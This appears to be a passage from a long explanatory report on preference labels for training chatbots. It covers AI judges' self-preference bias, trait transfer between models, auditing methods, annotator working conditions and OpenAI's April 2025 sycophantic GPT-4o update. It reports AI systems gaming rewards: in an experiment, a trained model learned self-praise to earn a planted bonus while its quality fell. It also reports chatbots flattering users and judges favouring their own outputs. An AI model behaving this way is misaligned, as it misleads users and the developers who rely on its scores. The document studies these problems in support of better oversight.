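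When judging a reading test, Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.3% of the vote, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers 30.0%, which was 6.5 points less than it gave other models'. Gemma-2-9B still showed a large bias on a benchmark of open-ended requests, where 22.9 points of its original 43.5% remained after the same comparison. Across nine datasets and 16 models, about half of the previously reported effects remained statistically significant. Most of the judges were small or are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

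In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no right answer and found no self-preference when they hid who had produced each selection. When they labelled selections as the judge's own or another's, scores rose or fell with the label, even if the label was false. Removing authorship labels is therefore a simple precaution.

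AI feedback may not be a sufficient substitute for human judgement, because AI judges can recognise their own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs when scoring against rubrics. On coding problems, this bias was especially strong for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. The apparent bias can also depend on whether judges score or rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

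Many public preference datasets pair responses from different models, so an AI judge that prefers its own writing will favour any responses it wrote. If the chatbot in training wrote both responses, the judge can't favour either one for its authorship. A similar problem arises when a developer uses the same model to label the training data and to evaluate the finished chatbot, because the evaluation will reward whatever leanings the chatbot learned from the labels.

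### Preference leakage and inherited traits

The last problem is that judges may favour text from models related to them, as well as their own. *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 study that Zhang and Yang cite, trained student models on text generated by different large models, then had those large models judge the students against each other. A judge tended to favour students trained on text it had generated. The study also considered judges descended from the model that generated the training text, and judges in the same model family.

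Part of this pattern could reflect a real difference in quality, if one large model trained better students. The evidence of bias is stronger when two judges compare the same two students and each favours its own, since both students can't be better. If a developer uses models from one company to generate responses, label them and evaluate the result, every stage may share the same biases and none would reveal them.

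*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that traits can pass between models through text that has no visible connection to those traits. The researchers instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained another copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

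A follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025), traced the transfer to a small number of tokens on which models with different biases would have made different predictions. The effect was fragile, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. It also concerns text that a model wrote, and a preference label carries much less information than a page of text, although Olmo 3's preference data shows that ordinary-looking pairs can also transfer sycophancy. The safest precaution is to use a judge and a text generator from a different model family than the chatbot, but this doesn't address errors that the families share.

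### What agreement with people proves

AI judges match human labels more often on some tasks than on others. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best judge scored 90.0% on LLMBar and 85.7% on a set of general instructions called PandaLM, but only 74.2% on votes from Arena visitors. A different model scored highest on each. In Hossain and colleagues' table, moving from small open models to the three frontier models raised accuracy by 23 points on RewardBench 2 but lowered it by one point on PKU-SafeRLHF. The capability that helps a judge spot wrong answers evidently helps it less in predicting people's judgements about safety.

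A low agreement score could also mean that the human labels are unstable. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of people prefer one response and 30% the other, and that the dataset contains one label per pair. A judge that always identifies the more popular response will match the dataset 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. A new annotator from the same population will match it only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The judge would beat the annotator by 12 points without having any information about quality that people lack.

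Yang and colleagues found that on PandaLM, the best AI judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.753, well below the 0.920 that people reached with each other. But on a set of technical answers, the best judge reached 0.620 and people only 0.562. The second result shows that the judge was close to the human consensus, or at least that a single annotator's labels were a poor guide to it.

Like a majority vote, the AI judge in the example would leave the other 30% out of the labels. Soft labels could record the split, but Kohli cites work that found AI judges poorly calibrated on the items that divide people.

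In the human preference votes that *JudgeSense* draws on, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. A program that always picked the longer response would therefore have agreed with people as often as the ideal judge in the example. To distinguish such a program from the ideal judge, a developer needs pairs of similar length, or pairs where the shorter response is better, with several human labels on each pair.

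### Reward hacking with rubrics

An AI judge that agrees well with people before training can still fail during training, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. The score then keeps rising while the quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by planting a known bias in the reward.

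The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions. A judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Because the researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could see when the model began to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

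Hacking began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the favoured feature already appeared in successful answers. On the instruction tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and hacking began around step 116. Self-praise was more common in failures, and hacking that relied on it began around step 478. Length and confident tone often accompany good answers, so a chatbot would probably learn to exploit a judge's bias towards them early in training.

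| Model | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained with the rubric alone | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training with the self-praise bonus left the model worse than it had been at the start. But on Arena-Hard, which an AI judge also scores, the self-praising model from the instruction runs got 10.5 and the cleanly trained one got 8.5, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have picked the wrong model.

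The experiment doesn't show how often hacking happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the biases and made the bonus large. They also measured "clean" quality with an AI judge. But the experiment exposes a weakness in checking a judge only once. Before step 60, the chatbot hadn't started to exploit any of these features, so a human review of the judge's labels at that point could easily have found no problem.

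### Dividing the work between people and judges

A developer can use human labels for some pairs and AI labels for others. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to combine them. The researchers, who also built MultiPref, collected both human and AI labels for its pairs. They trained reward models on many different mixtures of the two, learned to predict which mixtures worked, and used the predictions to decide which pairs to send to people. The resulting mixture produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

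Kohli describes another approach, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single model's confidence to send uncertain cases to people, with a statistical guarantee. This saves human effort where the judge's high confidence is reliable. But the guarantee is about the average, so confident mistakes can still cluster in one kind of request, and nobody will review them because they aren't escalated. Escalating cases where a panel of judges disagrees has the same gap, since Kohli found errors on which the panel was unanimous.

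A small human sample can also correct the average of many AI labels. Statisticians call one version prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = AI average on all pairs + (human average − AI average) on pairs with both labels

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer response in 60% of them. People label 500 of the same pairs and prefer the longer response in 50%, compared with 58% for the judge on those 500. Adding this difference to the judge's overall rate gives a corrected figure of 60 + (50 − 58) = 52%, which removes most of the judge's bias towards length.

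The saving is small. If the judge and the annotators agree on 80% of pairs, adding the other 9,500 AI labels only reduces the standard error from 2.2 percentage points, for the 500 human labels alone, to about 2.0. A refined version that gives the AI labels less weight does somewhat better, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no such method can cut the human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Developers who train a frontier model with a judge of the same generation are often in that position. The correction also applies to the average, so it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

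Most developers who keep people involved will probably use simple spot checks. These usually catch an AI judge that is wrong often, but they often miss one that is always wrong about something rare. If a judge fails on every pair in a category that makes up 1% of the data, a random check of 200 pairs will contain two of them on average and none 13% of the time. Annotators who agree with a sound judge 73% of the time would disagree with it on 54 of the 200 pairs, so two more disagreements would go unnoticed. Spot checks work better when developers sample sensitive categories and repeat the checks as the chatbot changes.

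### Annotators who use chatbots

All of these methods assume that human labels reflect human judgement, but some come from chatbots. Annotators paid per task can finish faster by pasting the prompt and both responses into a chatbot. Some projects, such as Skywork, openly allow this, while NVIDIA banned it for HelpSteer3. It is a problem when a developer thinks it is paying for an independent opinion but gets a model's instead.

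*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. In the study, 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarised medical abstracts, and an estimated 33% to 46% of them used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier that detects machine-written text. A larger follow-up by the same group put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by about half.

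Those figures are three years old, and chatbots have since become much better and more familiar. The figures also concern writing, where a chatbot saves far more effort than it does on a single click. More recently, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites a survey in which 22.5% of reviewers for a 2026 machine-learning conference admitted using a language model under a policy that forbade it. People tend to under-report breaking rules. For preference labels, roughly a quarter to a third is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, and the share could be much lower among screened experts.

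Agreement statistics won't reveal that annotators are copying a chatbot. Suppose 30% of annotators copy the same chatbot, which is about as accurate as they are, and two annotators agree 73% of the time unless both are copying. Both will be copying in 9% of random pairs, and those pairs always agree. Overall agreement therefore rises only to 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.73 = 75%, which most buyers would welcome as an improvement.

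The mixture does more damage when a developer uses the labels to validate an AI judge. If 30% of the labels were copied from a model, and the judge matches those 95% of the time but real human choices only 70% of the time, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 95 = 77.5%. That overstates the judge's agreement with people by 7.5 percentage points. Choices leave no text for a classifier to examine, so a developer has to check how the labels were produced, with keystroke and timing records or supervised sessions for the few hundred labels it uses as a reference.

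## What an outsider can learn by auditing preference data

At best, an outsider has a public dataset of prompts, pairs of responses and labels. They usually have no keystroke records and can't supervise the annotators. Reading 100,000 pairs at one a minute would take more than 40 working weeks, so auditors look for patterns. They can find out which kinds of response tended to win, and therefore what a reward model would probably learn. Finding out why the annotators chose those responses is much harder.

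### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the labels and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. They measure success by

agreement = pairs where an AI judge following the list picks the recorded winner / all pairs

The method has five steps:

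1. A language model reads each pair, learns which response won, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
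5. The method drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones.

The team first tried this on invented labels that followed known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the method often recovered something close to the rules. The team then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people had each judged. AI judges already agreed with most of these labels without any principles, so a good match would have been weak evidence that the principles helped. To get a clearer test, the researchers reversed every label. On 324 held-out pairs, the judge matched 34% of the reversed labels without principles and 61% with them.

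The principles clearly contained information about the labels. But reversing the judge's usual choices would have matched about 66% of the labels, so the written list captured less than the judge's unwritten standards did.

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often two of these principles matched the human label, with the share of pairs each applied to in brackets.

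| Choose the response that... | AlpacaEval | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |

The word "overly" makes the first result sound worse than it is. GPT-4o-mini applied this principle to 97% of Arena pairs, so it was probably picking the longer response whether or not the extra length was useful. The 73% for numbered lists comes from about 79 pairs and has a standard error of five percentage points.

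Small samples are a bigger problem when the method is used to explain a group's preferences. PRISM participants born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and the method suggested that they liked concise answers. This result came from only 30 pairs, with no separate pairs for testing. A principle unrelated to the labels, if it applied to all 30 pairs, would match at least 20 labels by chance about 5% of the time, so a search through 100 such principles would turn up about five. Conciseness is a reasonable guess that still needs to be tested on new labels.

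### Regression on a list of features

An auditor can also decide in advance which features to look for. A program or a language model records which response in each pair has more of each feature, and a logistic regression estimates how much each one matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ...)

Here φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight α shows how strongly the feature predicts winning. If A and B differ in only one feature, and that feature has a weight of 0.24, the response with more of it wins 56% of the time.

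*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used this method on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, including how truthful and assertive each response was and whether it matched the user's beliefs. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

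Matching the user's beliefs, biases or preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers preferred. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability that a response would be preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the crowdworkers were not simply rewarding flattery. The labels and models are now old, but the study gave early evidence that chatbots could learn sycophancy partly from the people who judged their responses.

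In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied a similar method to 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. They counted most features with a program and gave each of 116 models its own term in the regression, so that a feature wouldn't get credit just because strong models use it. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when a response has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

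| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

These effects are modest. A 27% rise in the odds turns an even chance of winning into 56%, and an 11% rise turns it into 53%. The effects also shrink as the researchers add features to the regression, because long answers tend to have bold text, headers and lists together. The full regression found no significant effect of lists, but an auditor who tested only lists would conclude that voters like them.

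A varied vocabulary was the strongest positive predictor in the full regression, at +16.8%. Few voters are likely to have checked for repeated words, so variety is probably a proxy for some other quality of the writing.

Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the site's ranking. Comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better than the original. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

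### Finding features without a list

A regression can detect only preferences for features that someone thought to list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) used a program to find the features instead.

For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of one response from that of the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference using about four features from a set of 32. They gave a language model five pairs where a feature was strong and had it describe the feature in words. A second model checked each description on up to 300 other pairs, and they dropped descriptions that didn't fit. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred over another of equal length.

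The team analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
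| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | States definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Arena visitors voted against refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers, while Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred refusals to answers that helped with violence or crime. Developers often combine public datasets, and combining these two would mean training a reward model on contradictory labels. Movva and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI for comparison, and it did not detect the Arena visitors' preference against refusals.

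The first two steps don't use the labels, so they can also show what annotators had the chance to prefer, and a developer could run them before paying for any labels. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the responses differed mainly in tone and in whether the model would engage with the topic. In Community Alignment, where the researchers had asked one model for four answers with diverse values, the responses differed more in content.

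The features explain only part of people's choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. Searching for features without using the labels need not reduce accuracy much, though. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) chose features only for how well they helped a language model reconstruct the responses. On Anthropic's dataset, 50 such features correctly predicted 68.1% of labels, compared with 68.9% for 14 features written by experts. On Reddit data, the automatic features did slightly better (67.9% against 65.9%).

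### Why a good predictor may not be the reason

Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, which is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. The principle "choose the longer response" will then match 70% of their labels, even though none of them cared about length.

Adding accuracy to the regression solves this problem only if the auditor can measure accuracy well. Suppose an AI judge identifies the more accurate response in 80% of pairs, whichever one is longer. In a regression with both features, length will keep exactly the weight it had on its own, because it still helps predict which response is more accurate when the judge is wrong. Length would lose its weight only if the judge were always right.

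This problem affects every method described so far. Movva and colleagues left out questions with correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Their results on other questions can still mislead. The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment seems to reflect annotators rejecting irrelevant answers rather than hostility to environmentalism. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt, and three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

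Asking people for their reasons helps a little. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature the program found in the pair. But 33.3% matched when the researchers substituted random features, so the program's features achieved about 41% of the possible improvement over chance. People are also often wrong about why they chose something.

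Asking a model or another person why a voter preferred an answer tells an auditor less than asking the voter. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 Arena votes, and reduced these to 21 categories. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). They then showed some of the pairs to 50 new people, who picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. This shows that the reasons are plausible, but GPT-4o and the new raters were both explaining a choice they hadn't made. The original voters may have skimmed both answers and picked the one with more headings.

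For some purposes, the annotators' reasons don't matter, because a reward model can learn any pattern in the labels regardless of its cause. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena labels on pairs where one response refused and the other was unsafe. They trained reward models on the original and edited labels and tested them on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Reversing the labels raised accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. More generally, a small share of corrupted labels can alter a model.

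### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI knew far more about its training signals than any outsider, and still released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

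OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate an encouraging reply within seconds, long before they learn whether the advice was good.

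A useful signal can do damage when its weight changes. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 1.5 points lower on user ratings.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer's overall lead |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = +0.50 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 |

The ratings are the same in every row, so an auditor who saw only the ratings could find that they favour flattery but couldn't predict which answer the chatbot would learn to give. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

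The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product, so this test relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem and was unlikely to expose it.

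Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

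The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite users to try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

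These accounts come from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and it called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. OpenAI might have learned from a regression like the one from 2023 that its users' ratings favoured agreement, but it would still have needed to test the combined reward.

### What the labels leave out

The choices in a dataset can look the same whether they come from a careful expert, a hurried volunteer or a language model. Without further records, an auditor can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

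| Missing record | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Guidelines in force | Blaming annotators for a preference that the developer asked for |
| Who labelled | Treating one group's taste as everybody's |
| Discarded items | Overestimating how much annotators agreed |
| Time spent | Treating a two-second click as a careful judgement |
| Edits | Attributing a label to an annotator after the developer has changed it |
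| Human or AI source | Treating an AI judge's habits as human preferences |

The first row may explain some of the conflict over refusals. For the harmlessness part of its 2022 data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, which it then treated as rejected, while Arena visitors could vote however they liked. The two groups might have agreed more if they had followed the same guidelines. Discretion measures like those of Buyl and colleagues don't solve this, because the auditor has to supply the principles.

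Movva and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem with editing labels. If they had released their corrected Arena labels without a note, a later auditor could have credited the site's visitors with 1,000 safe choices they never made.

Some influences on a vote don't appear in the text of the responses either. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper that introduced the French dataset, warns that a response may seem more reliable because it arrived faster, and that some users may not read both answers carefully. The data records how many messages a user sent before voting, but a user can send five messages and still skim every reply.

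Even one extra record, such as an ID for each annotator, can make an audit much more informative. Community Alignment includes these IDs, which let Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to bullet points. The overall win rate alone would suggest that almost nobody does, since replacing bullet points with paragraphs lowered it by 48 percentage points. Only the developer or its data vendor can supply most of these records.

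### Auditing the data, the reward model and the chatbot

An auditor with more access can examine the reward model or the finished chatbot as well as the data.

| What the auditor examines | What the audit could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Features that tended to win, contradictory datasets, and choices annotators never had | How much weight the data got in training |
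| Reward model | What training learned from the labels, including false rules | The effect of other rewards and training stages |
| Finished chatbot | Behaviour that users will meet, whatever caused it | Which labels or training stage caused it |

An auditor can test a reward model on new responses, which is a major advantage over working from a dataset alone. For example, the auditor can make a response longer without adding information and see whether the score rises. A dataset contains only the annotators' original choices, so the auditor can't find out how they would have judged the edited response at the time.

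Sharma and colleagues worked at or with Anthropic, so they could test the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher in 45% of cases. Each sycophantic response was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, so typical ones would probably have won less often.

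*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in a reward model's internal activity, and GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. Some features, such as one for ethical considerations like privacy and respect, tended to accompany preferred responses. An auditor could use these features to decide what to test, but would still need to edit responses and compare the scores before and after to confirm that a feature has the effect its description suggests.

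A chatbot's behavior depends on more than the preference data and the reward model. Sharma and colleagues measured how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model repeated the mistake less often when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed. The two tests differed in their prompts, their starting models and how they used the reward model. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

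Of the three, outsiders can usually test only the finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answer. Anyone who had saved GPT-4o's answers to a set of personal questions before April 24, 2025, and asked the same questions again on April 26 could have measured the change without seeing any labels, but couldn't have traced it to the thumbs-up button.

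## Who decides, documents and answers for preference labels

The guidelines, timing records and discarded labels that an outsider would need to audit preference labels often exist, but no single company holds them all. Google, for example, pays a vendor to find annotators, the vendor uses staffing firms, and other workers review the finished labels. Confidentiality terms stop many of these people from telling each other what they know.

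### From the developer to the annotator

One of Google's main vendors is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. In September 2025 the journalist Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on ten of its current and former workers, who rated and moderated the output of products such as Gemini. They told her that GlobalLogic started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", its better-paid specialists, and expanded to almost 2,000. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces her article.

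Some of these raters work for GlobalLogic and others for at least seven subcontractors, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Google doesn't publish the total number of its AI contractors. The Nation (2025) gives one estimate of up to 12,000 people at seven to ten firms.

Workers for Mercor, a vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, often don't know which company they are working for. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. He reported that managers called the customer only "the client" and gave each project a codename. Workers who found out the client's name could not tell even their colleagues. Some were so afraid of breaking the rules that they disguised the codenames online, writing "Poe" for a project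 called "Raven".

Hiding the client from annotators is reasonable, since an annotator who knows that Google is paying might rate Gemini too generously. But annotators also need to know what the chatbot is for. The better answer to a question about drug doses may depend on whether the user is a nurse or a teenager, and an annotator who knows neither the client nor the product has to guess unless the guidelines describe the chatbot's intended use.

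Vendors can be poorly informed too. People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor for chemists' work. The chemists finish a batch, and the project stops while the developer checks how the data affects the model. The developer then asks for something slightly different, and the new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor had estimated.

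Suppose the vendor priced each task at 40 minutes at $45 an hour, or $30. If the new instructions stretch the task to an hour, the vendor can pay the extra $15 itself, cut pay to $30 an hour, or keep the 40-minute limit and tell workers to go faster. So a developer that adds detail to its guidelines to get more careful labels can end up with more rushed ones.

These accounts suggest how decisions and knowledge come apart:

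| Who | What they decide | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What data it wants, which guidelines to approve, and how much the labels count in training | How rushed or confused the annotators were |
| Vendor | Whom to hire, what to pay and how long a task may take | What the developer will want next |
| Annotator | Which response wins | Who the client is and what the labels are for |
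| Reviewer | Whether the label stands | Why the annotator chose it |

### Time limits and changing instructions

One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading two such responses at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so the change would have cut the time left for fact-checking and rating from 26 minutes to 11.

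Another rater said the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently. Google also told its contractors in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. That note helps distinguish an informed label from a guess, but only if it stays attached to the label.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests that such complaints are common. Of its 160 respondents, 69% had to meet average time targets, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. An AI fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work.

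The survey can't show how common these problems are across the industry. The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The sample also included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbots. The report's figure of 87% who are "regularly" assigned tasks without adequate training seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed figures, 46% said this happened at least several times a week and another 37% at least once a month.

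Mercor's workers described similar pressure. One retail expert's time target per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. A worker whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues disappear from the project a day after they admitted exceeding the target. When workers asked for guidance, a manager might reply "Use your judgment" with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes.

A contractor called Victoria gave a similar account to bianet, a Turkish news site, in October 2026. She said her client drastically cut the time for each task while the workforce tripled, and team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing rubrics. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, by contrast, had a chat room where researchers settled edge cases. Contractors can also lose this kind of support. When Mercor moved thousands of people from one video-tagging project to an identical one at lower pay, the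 new workspace had no support or help channels.

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent. Many of the American data workers in the union survey valued the flexible hours. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

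High turnover still makes it hard to give annotators repeat items or ask them questions later. In Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

### What happened to the labels

Bad working conditions don't prove that the labels were bad. The best evidence of poor data concerns Scale AI, another large vendor. Inc. obtained internal documents about a programme that was supposed to give Google the work of experts. According to Futurism, contributors inundated the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and incorrect information. Random preference labels are harder to spot than gibberish in written work, because a random click on one of two responses looks the same as a considered choice.

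One GlobalLogic worker said that when two raters submitted different answers, they held a "consensus meeting" in which the more domineering one "bullied the other into changing their answers". Even without bullying, such meetings inflate the measured agreement between raters. If two raters originally agree on 73% of pairs and then settle all the rest in meetings, the finished dataset shows 100% agreement. A developer who keeps each rater's first answer can still measure the original agreement.

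Reviewers can also replace a better judgement with a worse one. A former worker for Outlier, which Scale AI owns, told the union's researchers that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their work on business. Managers discouraged appeals and advised producing more good work to raise the average. Another worker, at GlobalLogic, had to reach 97% accuracy. Such a target makes sense for checking dates, but for preference labels, on which careful people often agree only about 73% of the time, it would reward annotators for predicting the reviewer's choice.

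Pressure can also make timing records inaccurate. Mercor used software called Insightful to monitor workers' computers, and Chris turned it off while he read instructions so that he would appear faster. If he went over the target, he stopped the clock and kept working without pay. An auditor would think he worked quickly, when he had been slow and possibly careful. The retail expert turned the software off so that she could ask Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer, and then have another chatbot make the result sound more human.

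Shorter time limits plausibly made preference labels less accurate, but this is still an inference because none of these accounts compares labels on the same pairs under long and short limits. The mouse-tracking study of Anthropic's data is a reason for caution, since annotators who disagreed had read about as much as those who agreed. A vendor could test the effect by randomly assigning annotators a limit of 15 or 30 minutes on the same 200 pairs and comparing both groups' choices with those of experts who had no limit.

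It is also unclear how Google uses its raters' work. The company told the Guardian that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* repeats an allegation, first reported in Wired, that GlobalLogic's human raters are being used to train Google's AI. Google's statement does not rule out indirect influence. If Google uses ratings to help decide which version of Gemini to release, they affect what users get even if it never trains a reward model on them.

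### The Scale AI exposure

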